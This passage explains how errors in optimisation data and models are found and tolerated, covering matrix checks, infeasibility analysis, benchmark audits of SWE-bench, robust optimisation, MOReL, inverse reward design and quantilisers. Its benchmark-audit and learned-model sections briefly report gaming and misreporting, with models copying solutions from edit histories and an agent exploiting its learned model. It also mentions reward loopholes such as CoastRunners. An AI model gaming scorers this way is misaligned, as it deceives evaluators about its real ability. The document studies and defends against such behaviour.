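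A silent assumption can be harmless, but the study doesn't measure whether it affects the quality of the answer. In the four-location example, the shortest round trip is 45 in either direction. If the driver may finish at the last stop, D-A-B-C is 31 and D-C-B-A is 35. An agent that wrongly assumed a return to the depot could therefore recommend either the best route or one that is 4 longer, depending on which direction the solver returned.

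A language model can also leave out a constraint that the description includes. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts label 6,292 optimisation problems written by language models. Up to 31.1 percent of a model's answers with the correct optimal value still contained a mistake in the formulation or the code. A model might write "at most two" where the description requires exactly two, or omit a limit that doesn't affect the optimum for the current data. The omission would matter only when the data changed, perhaps long after someone had approved the code.

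### Whether common sense can fill the gaps

Dantzig's doctor trusted people not to eat too much salt. A language model has presumably read enough about salt to reject 200 bouillon cubes a day, so it might supply such missing limits itself. Some evidence supports this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out from an unlabelled map that it should complete laps, and *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that language models can infer requirements that a prompt omits.

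But the same study found that they do so inconsistently across prompts and models. Listing every requirement did not solve the problem either, because long lists overwhelmed the models. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) compared complete and incomplete prompts in mathematics, medicine and coding, and found that the incomplete ones scored 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points lower. The models rarely recognised that information was missing, and the paper concludes that the user has to supply it.

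Common sense is most useful for facts that hold almost everywhere, such as the danger of too much salt. It can't supply the overtime wage at a particular factory, but related data sometimes can, and an estimate made this way is at least based on evidence about that factory. *NLData2Opt* (2026) includes tasks in which a language model has to forecast missing values from tables before it writes the optimisation problem.

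Even a good general guess may not be accurate enough. In the invented diet example, guessing that vinegar is 90 percent water, when it is 95 percent, would lead to the same 8.33 kg a day as the false zero. Most people would notice something wrong with that menu, but the factory's plan would look normal. A plausible guess can therefore be harder to catch than a zero, especially if the agent doesn't report it. The program built by Sadeghi and colleagues records the numbers it had to guess, much as OSRM lists the driving times it estimated. A user could check those entries before relying on the plan.

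## Auditing the data before the optimiser runs

An audit takes the least work if it begins with checks that a computer can run on every entry. Real-world measurements, such as timing a drive along a road, can wait until the auditor knows which entries could change the plan. A sensible order is to check the data first, then the constraints and the objective, then the remaining gaps.

For *It Was a Magical Box* (2025), Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models for hospitals, factories, delivery companies and other organisations. Two estimated that they spent 70 percent of their time cleaning data. Several judged the finished model by informal "sniff tests", which depend on somebody noticing that a plan looks odd.

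### Checking the data

The table lists checks for a distance matrix, in the order in which to run them.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every required pair has a value, and blanks stay blank | Failed lookups, late additions | Blanks that software has already filled |
| Each value is in a plausible range for its unit | Negative prices, impossible speeds | Wrong values of an ordinary size |
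| Every name in one table exists in the others | Orders from a customer with no location | Two customers with swapped names |
| No place is at (0, 0) or shares its coordinates without a reason | Failed address lookups | An address in the wrong town |
| No road is shorter than the straight line | Kilometres in place of metres, some misplaced rows | Roads that are too long |
| No zeros off the diagonal without a reason | Blanks read as zero | Blanks filled with an estimate |
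| The two directions roughly agree | A typing error in one direction | The same error in both |
| No direct trip is longer than a detour through a third place | Isolated false zeros and huge numbers | Errors that affect the whole matrix alike |
| A record lists every filled-in value | Guesses that look like measurements | Guesses nobody recorded |

The completeness check has to start from the list of places, because a program that only looks for blanks in the matrix will miss a customer who has no row. Two hundred places, for example, need 39,800 entries. The check also has to run before any rule fills in the blanks. Storing each blank as a marker that can't be used in arithmetic helps, because a program will then stop if it tries to add the marker to a distance.

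Some modelling languages let the modeller state the permitted range of an entry next to its name. In *Diet lecture*, Dominguez Velad's version of the packaged-dinner problem requires every price to be above zero and every maximum to be at least as large as the corresponding minimum. A blank price read as zero would break the first rule. But the vitamin contents only have to be zero or more, because the chicken dinner really does have a zero for vitamin C, so the range can't catch a vitamin entry that is wrongly zero.

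Range checks also catch some unit errors. Nextmv's software expects speeds in metres per second, so someone who types 36 for a van that averages 36 km/h has entered a speed of 130 km/h. A limit on van speeds would catch this.

Comparing road distances with straight-line distances can reveal a subtler fault, which is stops listed in the wrong order. The rows of Nextmv's matrix have no labels and follow the order of the stops in another part of the file. In the Kyoto example, the stops are the Fushimi Inari shrine, the Kiyomizu-dera temple and Nijō Castle. If someone swapped the first two in the list, the matrix would give 4,500 metres for the drive from the shrine to the castle. Their coordinates are about 5,700 metres apart, so the entry must be wrong. But if someone swapped the first and third stops, every road distance would still be longer than the straight-line distance, and the check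 would miss the error.

Zeros and shared coordinates need a closer look but may be correct, since two customers may live in the same building and a vehicle's starting place may not matter. A list of permitted zeros lets the program stop at any other zero. A symmetry check also needs a tolerance, because the two directions of OSRM's drive in Berlin differ by about 3 percent, and a one-way system or a motorway exit can make the difference much larger.

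The check on detours uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct trip can't be longer than a trip through a third place. In the four-location example, reading the blank between A and C as zero breaks the rule twice:

- From D to C is 14, but going through A would be 10 + 0 = 10.
- From A to B is 12, but going through C would be 0 + 9 = 9.

Each contradiction involves three entries and doesn't show which one is wrong. But the distance from A to C is the only entry that the two contradictions share, so it is the most likely to be wrong. A whole row of false zeros shows up in a similar way. If a stop P appears to be at zero distance from D, A, B and C, all six distances between those four places contradict the zeros, and all six contradictions involve P.

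A matrix of zeros passes this check, because zero is not more than zero plus zero. So does a matrix with every distance in miles instead of kilometres. The straight-line estimate of 15 between A and C also passes, although the road distance is 18.

The check can also raise false alarms. OSRM's distances are for the fastest routes, and the fastest route from A to C may be a long motorway even if there is a shorter road through B. Driving times are safer to test because the fastest route can't take longer than a detour through B, apart from small effects such as rounding.

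### Testing the model

The next step is to look for missing constraints and costs. In an example from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a company chooses which sites to open to serve its customers. The lowest cost in the correct model is 590. If the modeller leaves out the fixed cost of opening a site, the solver returns 315. If the modeller leaves out the sites' capacities, the solver returns 565 and assigns all the demand to one site, which has a capacity of only 65. The solver labels all three results "optimal".

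One developer who spoke to Lawless and colleagues starts with no constraints and adds them one at a time, checking whether the solution behaves as expected. This can expose a constraint that has no effect because someone typed it with the wrong sign or unit, but not one that nobody has thought of. To find those missing constraints, the modeller needs the people who will carry out the plan. Another developer said that customers almost always point out something missing from the model.

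If the solver reports that the problem is unbounded, a simple test is to give every variable a very large temporary limit and solve again. The variables that reach their limits are the ones to examine. A more exact method uses the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has, built from the same numbers. If the original problem is unbounded, its dual is infeasible. *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007) explains that a tool for finding the cause of an infeasible dual therefore also finds a smallest set of variables that can grow forever.

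A bounded problem can still lack important limits. To find the missing ones, the modeller can ignore the objective and have the solver maximise each variable in turn. In the invented diet, the maximums are 6 kg of vegetables, 0.6 kg of bread and 8.33 kg of vinegar, whether or not the entry for vinegar's water is correct. With this test, Dantzig could have found the bouillon cubes and the bran on the first day instead of one menu at a time, though it would have taken about 500 extra runs on a 1950s computer. The test doesn't detect harmful combinations of amounts that are each acceptable on their own.

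### Finding the cause of an infeasible problem

Suppose the bakery has to bake at least 80 trays between five and eight in the morning. Each of its two ovens can bake 20 trays an hour, but the second oven's capacity was left blank and the software has read it as zero. The model also has four harmless limits, such as the amount of flour and the space in the van. No plan meets all seven constraints, because the first oven can bake only 60 trays in three hours.

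The usual way to find the conflict is to look for an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints that can't all hold but could if any one were removed. In *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs*, Chinneck and Dravnieks (1991) argued that large models had become harder to formulate correctly than to solve, and presented a series of filters for isolating such sets.

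The deletion filter works as follows:

1. Drop one constraint and test whether the rest are feasible.
2. If they are still infeasible, leave the constraint out for good.
3. If they have become feasible, put it back.
4. Repeat until every constraint has had its turn.

After seven tests, three of the bakery's constraints remain: at least 80 trays in total, at most 60 from the first oven and at most 0 from the second. These can't all be met, and anyone who knows the bakery will see which one is wrong.

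According to Chinneck, the filter usually takes a small fraction of the time the solver needed to find that a linear program was infeasible. It can be very slow if some variables must be whole numbers. Such tools have long been common. In a 2003 survey of 44 solvers and modelling systems, 27 could analyse infeasible problems.

An IIS can still be hard to read. One of Chinneck's examples has 22 equations and five bounds. Adding the equations cancels most of the variables and shows that four flows must total at least 60,342 units, but their limits allow only 53,886.

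*How to Analyze the Results of Linear Programs* (Greenberg, 1993) distinguishes an isolation, which is a part of the model that probably contains the cause of a fault, from a diagnosis, which also explains it. In the bakery, the IIS is only an isolation. Ordering 20 fewer trays or raising either oven's limit by 20 would make the problem feasible, but the correct repair is to enter the second oven's real capacity of 60. SAS's *The Linear Programming Solver* warns that repeated repairs can produce different models, depending on which limits the user relaxes. For unbounded problems, *SLAI T-Rex* has the good rule that a repair must not invent a value merely to make the model bounded.

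This method finds only contradictions. If the bakery needed 60 trays instead of 80, the first oven could bake them all and the false zero would cause no error.

Greenberg also worked on explaining solutions that do exist. *The ANALYZE rulebase for supporting LP analysis* (1996) describes rules that let a program explain how a plan would change if an entry were different ("What if?") and why a value is what it is ("Why?"). For the vinegar menu, a useful answer to "Why?" would be that vinegar appears to supply 14 times as much dry weight per kcal as vegetables, which would lead a reader to the entry that is wrong.

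### Replaying a past plan

The auditor should also test the model on a plan that somebody has already carried out, such as last Tuesday's round, and compare the model's figures with the records. If the model rejects a plan that a driver completed, a limit is too tight or an entry is wrong. If the totals differ, the auditor compares the figures for each leg. If the van drove the tour that the solver chose because of the false zero, the whole difference would be on the leg from A to C.

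A replay tests only the entries that the old plan used. If the van has always driven D-A-B-C-D, the false zero won't affect the comparison, even though it will change the plan as soon as the optimiser runs. The past rounds should therefore be as varied as possible.

Totals can also agree by coincidence. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi, 2025) describes a factory that makes x gearbox housings and y brackets per shift. Inspection allows at most 8 items in total, and machine time requires 2x + y ≤ 10. Suppose a modeller forgets the inspection limit. If a housing earns $140 and a bracket $60, the correct and faulty models both recommend 5 housings and no brackets, for $700. If a housing earns $120 and a bracket $90, the correct model recommends 2 housings and 6 brackets, for $780, but the faulty one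 recommends 10 brackets, for $900. An auditor who tried only the first pair of profits would have approved the faulty model.

### Ranking the gaps by their effect on the plan

Even a careful audit leaves gaps, and filling them all may take more work than the better plan is worth. A gap matters only if some value it could realistically have would change the plan. We can check whether the blank between A and C matters with two short calculations.

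The other entries limit the distance to between 4 and 21, assuming that the entries are shortest distances and the same in both directions. The trip through B is 12 + 9 = 21, so the distance can't be longer than that. If it were less than 4, going from D to C through A would be shorter than 10 + 4 = 14, which is the listed distance from D to C.

The second calculation gives the threshold at which the plan changes:

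threshold = length of the best tour that avoids the road − length of the best tour that uses it, not counting the road itself

For A to C, this threshold is 45 − 39 = 6. If the road is longer than 6, the best plan avoids it. Most of the possible range is above 6, and one measurement would confirm that the road is too long, since its true length is 18. An auditor who trusts the coordinates doesn't need to measure it, because the straight line between A and C is 15 and no road can be shorter.

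The table gives the results of leaving out each distance in the example, one at a time. The last column is the most the van could lose by driving D-A-B-C-D without measuring the missing distance.

| Missing distance | Range allowed by the other entries | Best tour changes if it is | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 4 to 21 | below 6 | 2 |
| A to B | 10 to 27 | above 24 | 3 |
| B to C | 6 to 30 | above 28 | 2 |
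| D to A | 8 to 32 | above 29 | 3 |
| D to B | 5 to 22 | below 8 | 3 |
| D to C | 11 to 28 | above 26 | 2 |

Any of the six gaps could change the best tour, but none could cause the van a loss of more than 3. An auditor with many gaps should start with those that could cause the largest losses, and may reasonably skip a gap if measuring it would cost more than the largest loss it could cause.

Each threshold assumes that the other entries are correct, but two missing entries can change the plan together even when neither would alone. Suppose the distances from A to C and from D to B are both missing and are really 12 and 13. Each is above its own threshold, so neither gap would change the plan by itself. With both missing, the tour D-A-C-B-D comes to 44, which is shorter than the usual 45.

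Thresholds also help find errors that keep a good option out of the plan. In the invented diet without vinegar, someone had typed the dry weight of vegetables as 0.06 kg instead of 0.1, so the solver chose bread. Vegetables would replace bread if their entry were above 250 × 0.65 ÷ 2,500 = 0.065. The typed value is only 8 percent below that threshold, so it belongs near the top of the list to recheck, even though the menu contains no vegetables.

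### Checking the entries a plan depends on

Calculating a threshold for a road means solving the routing problem twice, which is slow if there are hundreds of gaps. It is easier to check only the entries that the optimiser's plan depends on. A round of 200 places uses only 200 of the 39,800 distances. The auditor solves the problem, lists the entries the plan depends on, measures and corrects those that nobody has verified, and repeats these steps until the plan depends only on verified entries. If the problem has limits on time or capacity, the list should include the entries in every limit that the plan reaches.

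Whether the final plan is the best one depends on how the auditor fills the remaining gaps. For example, if the best tour uses the road from A to B but the software enters a million for that road, the solver avoids it, and the process stops without anyone measuring it.

The solution is to fill each gap with the lowest value it could have, which is 10 for A to B. The solver then returns D-A-B-C-D with a total of 43. When the auditor measures the road, its actual value is 12, so the total rises to 45, but the tour is still the best. If A to C is missing instead and the auditor enters 4, the solver first returns D-A-C-B-D, also with a total of 43. The measured value raises that total to 57, so the solver switches to D-A-B-C-D.

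If the gaps are filled with low values, the last plan is certain to be the best, provided that the verified entries are correct and the solver finds the shortest tour. Every other tour is at least as long as the chosen one in the data, and it cannot be shorter in reality than it is in the data. Straight-line distances are suitable low values for roads. The early plans serve only to choose what to measure, and no driver should follow them.

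### Estimating what the audit misses

An audit that finds six faults may have found all of them or only a few. Planting known faults in a copy of the data, without telling the auditor where they are, gives an estimate of the share the audit catches. Suppose the audit catches 15 of 20 planted faults, along with six real ones. If it catches real faults at the same 75 percent rate, the data had about 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 real faults, and about two remain undetected.

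With only 20 planted faults, this estimate is rough. The audit's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 percent, so between about one and six real faults may remain. The planted faults also have to resemble the real ones. If the audit caught all ten planted blanks but only five of ten planted numbers with swapped digits, its overall rate of 75 percent would be too high for swapped digits.

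Programmers use a similar method, mutation testing, to judge whether their tests would catch a bug. Zadorojniy and colleagues applied it to optimisation models. Language models read a description of each problem, then wrote tests and an optimisation model for it. The researchers' program then altered one constraint, for example from x + y ≤ 8 to x + y ≤ 7, and ran the tests on the result. Across 97 problems, the tests caught 76 percent of the planted faults. When a weaker language model wrote the optimisation models, the tests caught 69 percent.

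The researchers also tried their tests on nine models from outside the process. The tests rejected both faulty models, but also two of the seven correct ones. False alarms matter because people start to ignore a check that is often wrong.

Some of the faults the tests missed may have had no effect on the optimal plan. Zadorojniy and colleagues prove that if the plan reaches the limits set by d of a problem's m constraints, the tests catch a random change to one constraint with probability at least d/m. The proof assumes that the tests detect any change to a constraint whose limit the plan reaches. For a problem with two variables and 50 constraints, where the optimal plan typically reaches two limits, the guaranteed probability is only 4 percent. A fault in one of the other 48 constraints may be harmless today but affect the plan when prices or demand change.

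These faults were in constraints. Published detection rates for faults in input data seem to be scarce, as do error rates for the data behind real plans. More figures exist for optimisation models written by language models. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) reports that missing constraints made up 37.3 percent of the errors on one collection of problems and 20 percent on another. The collections themselves contain faults. *OptiMind* reports that its experts reviewed several test sets four times over a month and found missing data, wrong answers and problems with no feasible solution.

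### Auditing tasks for AI systems

In a task for an AI system, the auditor has to check the files and compare the instructions with the scorer. Two audits of coding benchmarks show how often the instructions and the scorer disagree, even after experts have reviewed the tasks.

SWE-bench is a collection of tasks from open-source software projects. A model is given a description of a problem in a program and has to write a fix, which must pass hidden tests written for the developers' own fix. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and in 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

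In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reported a further audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4 percent of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too strict and rejected working repairs. One test required a function with the name get_annotation, which the description never mentioned.
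- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single problem, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other flaws.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, and this audit did not cover the other 362. Choosing tasks that a model often fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it tends to miss tests that accept bad work, because models tend to pass those.

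Unexpected success is also a warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting in training, from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, and this review found 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

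The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 27.4 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 72.6 percent. The best model must therefore have passed broken tasks that made up at least 8 percent of the benchmark, or 14 percent by the engineers' count. It may have passed some of them because their tests checked too little. In 9.4 percent of all tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often, while the agents found it in only 4.1 percent. The model may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

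The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no deeper review, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. OpenAI does not say how many the filter missed, though planted faults could have provided an estimate. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. That range may be lower than OpenAI's figure partly because tasks with weak tests are broken but still solvable.

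Running a known good solution through the scorer has the same limitation as replaying a past plan. The developers' own repair passes even the strictest tests because the tests were made to fit it. A second solution, written from the description alone, is a better check for a scorer that is too strict. Running a deliberately incomplete solution shows whether the scorer is too lenient. In the data-entry task with the empty file, the scorer would have failed an honest trial run and passed one with a made-up summary, which would have shown the designers that it was both too strict and too lenient.

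## Optimisers designed to tolerate errors in the model

Even a thorough audit leaves some errors in the data. An optimiser can allow for them by planning for the worst values its entries might have, by avoiding actions whose results its model can't predict, by treating its objective as uncertain, or by staying close to plans that people already trust. The false zero between A and C in the four-location example is a useful test, because some of these methods give no protection against it.

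### Robust optimisation

A robust plan has to meet every constraint for all the data in a chosen set. Suppose a constraint is Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, and each entry aⱼ could be wrong by up to δⱼ in either direction. The left side is largest when every error points the wrong way, so the robust form is

Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that A. L. Soyster studied this version as early as 1973. A few extra variables can replace the absolute values, so the problem remains a linear program.

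For example, if the distances between the four locations are in minutes and any drive may take up to 20 percent longer than planned, the best tour, D-A-B-C-D, takes 45 minutes as planned and 54 at worst. If the van has to be back within 51 minutes, the robust constraint rules out this tour and the two longer ones, leaving no plan.

It may be too cautious to assume that all four drives run late on the same day. Dimitris Bertsimas, who also worked on Boston's school times, and Melvyn Sim proposed a limit, Γ, on how many entries in a constraint can go wrong together (*The Price of Robustness*, 2004). The constraint then adds only the Γ largest of the terms δⱼ|xⱼ|, and the problem still stays linear. For D-A-B-C-D, the possible delays are 2.8, 2.4, 2 and 1.8 minutes:

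| Drives that may run late together (Γ) | Longest possible tour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 minutes |
| 1 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 52.2 |
| 4 | 54 |

With Γ at 2, the van can take the tour and meet the 51-minute limit. Setting Γ at 2 is reasonable if the delays have separate causes, such as a parked lorry on one street. But snow may delay all four drives, and the van could then miss the limit.

Protecting a solution against errors in the model can reduce its calculated performance very little. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski called it surprising that there was almost no loss in the NETLIB problems. The calculated loss was larger in their antenna example. The table gives the antenna's sensitivity in the unwanted directions, which should be low. Both robust designs were meant to withstand errors of 0.1 percent.

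| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, all errors at their worst | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |
| Robust, random errors | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |

The last design is less cautious because it assumes that the errors are random and therefore unlikely to all reach their worst values together. Both robust designs perform several times worse than the ordinary one when the settings are exact, but no manufacturer could build the antenna that precisely.

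In another example, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had an optimiser design a frame of thin bars to be as rigid as possible under one specified load. Other loads were missing from the model, and one only 1 percent as large could bend the frame 17 times as much. When they added small loads from other directions to the model, the new frame was only 0.2 percent less rigid under the main load and stayed almost as rigid under all the others. It was robust to these loads because the model included them.

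### The false zero

Modellers often set the margin of error as a percentage of each entry. Twenty percent of zero is zero, so a false zero gets no margin. If the software reads the blank between A and C as zero, the robust optimiser calculates the longest possible times as 46.8 minutes for D-A-C-B-D and 54 for D-A-B-C-D. It chooses the first route and guarantees a maximum of 46.8 minutes, but that route takes 57 minutes even without delays.

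The NETLIB study had the same limitation. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated simple fractions, including zero, as exact. This was sensible, because most zeros in a linear program correctly show that a variable has nothing to do with a constraint. But the study therefore doesn't show how robust optimisation handles a false zero. The guarantee holds only if the true data lie within the chosen set, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski state this assumption explicitly in their textbook.

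If the software leaves the entry blank, the modeller can give it a range that reflects what is known. In the example, the other distances limit A to C to between 4 and 21. If the optimiser takes those other distances as exact, D-A-C-B-D could be as long as 60, so it correctly chooses D-A-B-C-D, which has a length of 45.

The same caution can lead to a worse plan. Suppose the distance from A to B is missing instead. It must lie between 10 and 27, so D-A-B-C-D could be as long as 60. The robust optimiser therefore chooses D-A-C-B-D, which is certain to be 57. The missing distance is really 12, so the van drives 12 further than necessary to avoid the risk of driving 3 further. An optimiser that minimised the largest possible excess over the best tour would have kept D-A-B-C-D, because it could be at most 3 longer than the best tour, while D-A-C-B-D could be up to 14 longer.

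Another way to be less cautious is to require only that the plan meet its constraints with, say, 99 percent probability. This method needs a probability for each possible error, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski think these probabilities are rarely available. They add that a probabilistic guarantee suits a call centre with thousands of customers better than a person who depends on one pension fund.

### Pessimistic planning in learned models

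An agent that trains inside a learned model needs a similar safeguard, but nobody can write down a margin for each of a neural network's predictions. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, estimate the margin from disagreement between several networks. Their method is for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything in the real environment. It works as follows:

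1. Train four networks on the same recordings to predict the result of each action. Each starts from different random settings and receives the data in a different order.
2. Compare their predictions for each situation and action. If any two differ by more than a set threshold, label that combination "unknown".
3. Build a model in which every unknown action leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and which carries a large penalty.
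4. Train the agent in this model.

Suppose the bakery's recordings contain no trips on the river road. The four networks might predict 15, 28, 40 and 55 minutes for it, so the planner would avoid it. If they predicted between 18 and 20 minutes for another road that the van had rarely used, the planner could use that road.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this pessimistic model can't be far above its true value. If the model starts from the right situations, the excess is at most

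2αRh(h − 1)

R is the largest reward or penalty for one step, h is the effective horizon and α is the largest error in the predictions labelled "known". With R = 1, α = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, the excess is at most 1.8, on a scale from −10 to 10. With a horizon of 100, it is at most 198, on a scale from −100 to 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. As with the safe horizon, small errors matter much more in long plans. This method has the advantage that errors in the unknown region don't count towards α.

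Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots, with five sets of recordings for each. MOReL had the best average result in 12 of the 20 cases, and the next best method led in 5. An agent trained in a learned model without the penalty did about as well as some earlier methods at first. But for three of the robots, its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of training, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent was exploiting the model. MOReL's performance rose almost steadily, and its score in the pessimistic model never went far above its real score.

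A milder alternative is to reduce the predicted reward by a penalty that grows with the uncertainty. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as the main difference between MOReL and MOPO, a method from the same year as MOReL. If an uncertain action is predicted to earn 10 points and the penalty is 6, a MOPO agent values it at 4 and may still choose it, whereas MOReL forbids it once the disagreement passes the threshold. On a second set of 12 tests, scored so that 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37, but MOPO did better in all four tests with one of the three robots.

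*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls MOReL the canonical method of this kind. It also describes variants from 2021 and 2022 that use the model's uncertainty to lower the agent's value estimates for unfamiliar actions, instead of sending the agent to HALT.

How much pessimism lowers performance depends on the recordings. With data from a partly trained agent, MOReL scored 3,642 on a one-legged hopping robot and 3,663 on a four-legged one. With data from an untrained agent, the scores fell to 2,354 and 1,001. Kidambi and colleagues prove that some loss of performance is unavoidable for any offline method if the recordings don't cover what the best policy would do.

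Pessimism gives no protection when the model is confidently wrong. In theory, MOReL labels a prediction "known" only if its accuracy is guaranteed. In practice, it applies the label when four networks trained on the same recordings make similar predictions. If the bakery's log gives zero minutes for every trip from A to C, all four networks will learn to predict about zero, so the planner will apply no penalty and send the van that way. Adding more networks would not help, because they would learn from the same log. MOReL also assumes that the reward function is correct, so it can't avoid a harm that the reward leaves out.

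### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, deal with faults in the objective. They treat the stated objective as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. Their main assumption is that designers tend to choose objectives that produce good behaviour in that environment. In symbols,

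P(stated objective | intended objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how good the resulting behaviour is by the intended objective, and β is larger for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence under each explanation into the probability of each explanation, then gives a probability for every possible intended objective.

In the paper's main example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets, and forgets that it might meet lava. On those maps, the robot behaves the same way whether its objective penalises lava, ignores it or rewards it. The robot therefore can't infer from Alice's choice of objective whether she wants it to avoid lava, and it should treat all three objectives as possible.

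An invented map shows how the robot can use this. Each step costs 1 point. The direct route has five steps, one of them on lava, and the detour has eight steps on dirt. Suppose the robot considers three values for the lava square equally likely:

| Extra points for the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −8 |
| 0 | −5 | −8 |
| +10 | 5 | −8 |
| Average | −5 | −8 |
| Worst case | −15 | −8 |

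A robot that took Alice's objective literally would count the lava as 0 and go straight across. A robot that maximised the average would do the same, because the lava's possible values cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

In the experiment, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. The researchers counted how often the robot touched lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain, including lava. In another, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on a second. A literal robot might head for the lava if it was closer than the target, while the cautious robot went to the terrain that both sensors identified as the target.

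In the harder versions, the robot had no signal for lava, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one in both the simple and harder versions. Both robots did worse when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program was fairly likely to mistake some of the lava for a target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to work out Alice's intentions from the classified squares instead of the original measurements.

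The result also depended on how the researchers defined the worst case. Taking the worst possible objective separately at each step was much more reliable than taking one for the whole route. A worst case also needs a reference point for the scores. If the researchers set all the features of one action to zero, that action would score zero under every possible objective, and the robot would choose it unless the alternative scored above zero under all of them. Comparing each route with typical behaviour on the training maps worked best here, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right reference point to vary with the situation.

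*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the intended objective can include terms that the stated one lacks, but the robot must be able to represent them. If it saw each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three colours would probably not describe what Alice wants.

The method also doesn't protect against a loophole that was already in the environment the designer had in mind. The boat in CoastRunners found its lagoon in the game it trained on. A robot that assumed the designers knew this game well would take the high score for circling as evidence that they wanted it. The method doesn't help with the false zero either. The owner of the van does want a short tour, so doubting the objective doesn't correct the wrong distance.

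### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits how far an optimiser can depart from plans that people trust. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI, the research institute where she worked, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of a system that is supposed to make money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

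*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the quantilization rule. The system starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as those that experienced people have made, and ranks them by the stated objective. It then draws one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1, the system imitates people. As q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary optimiser that chooses among the trusted plans.

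The bound on harm takes two steps. First, a plan a in the top fraction has its probability multiplied by 1/q, and plans outside it have a probability of zero. (A plan on the boundary gets whatever probability is left.) So if Q is the quantiliser's distribution,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Second, let h(a) be the harm that plan a causes and the objective leaves out, where h(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the plans gives

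Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, whatever the objective has left out.

Suppose a coffee shop has 1,000 past rosters, one of which would cause an unrecorded loss of $10,000. A roster picked at random has an expected loss of $10. In the worst case, the harmful roster has the highest score. The table shows the largest expected loss for each q and how far the average score rises if the scores follow a bell curve.

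| q | Rosters to draw from | Average score above the mean, in standard deviations | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | $10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.8 | $100 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.7 | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.2 | $10,000 |

With q at 0.1, the shop gets more than half the available improvement in the score with a hundredth of the largest expected loss.

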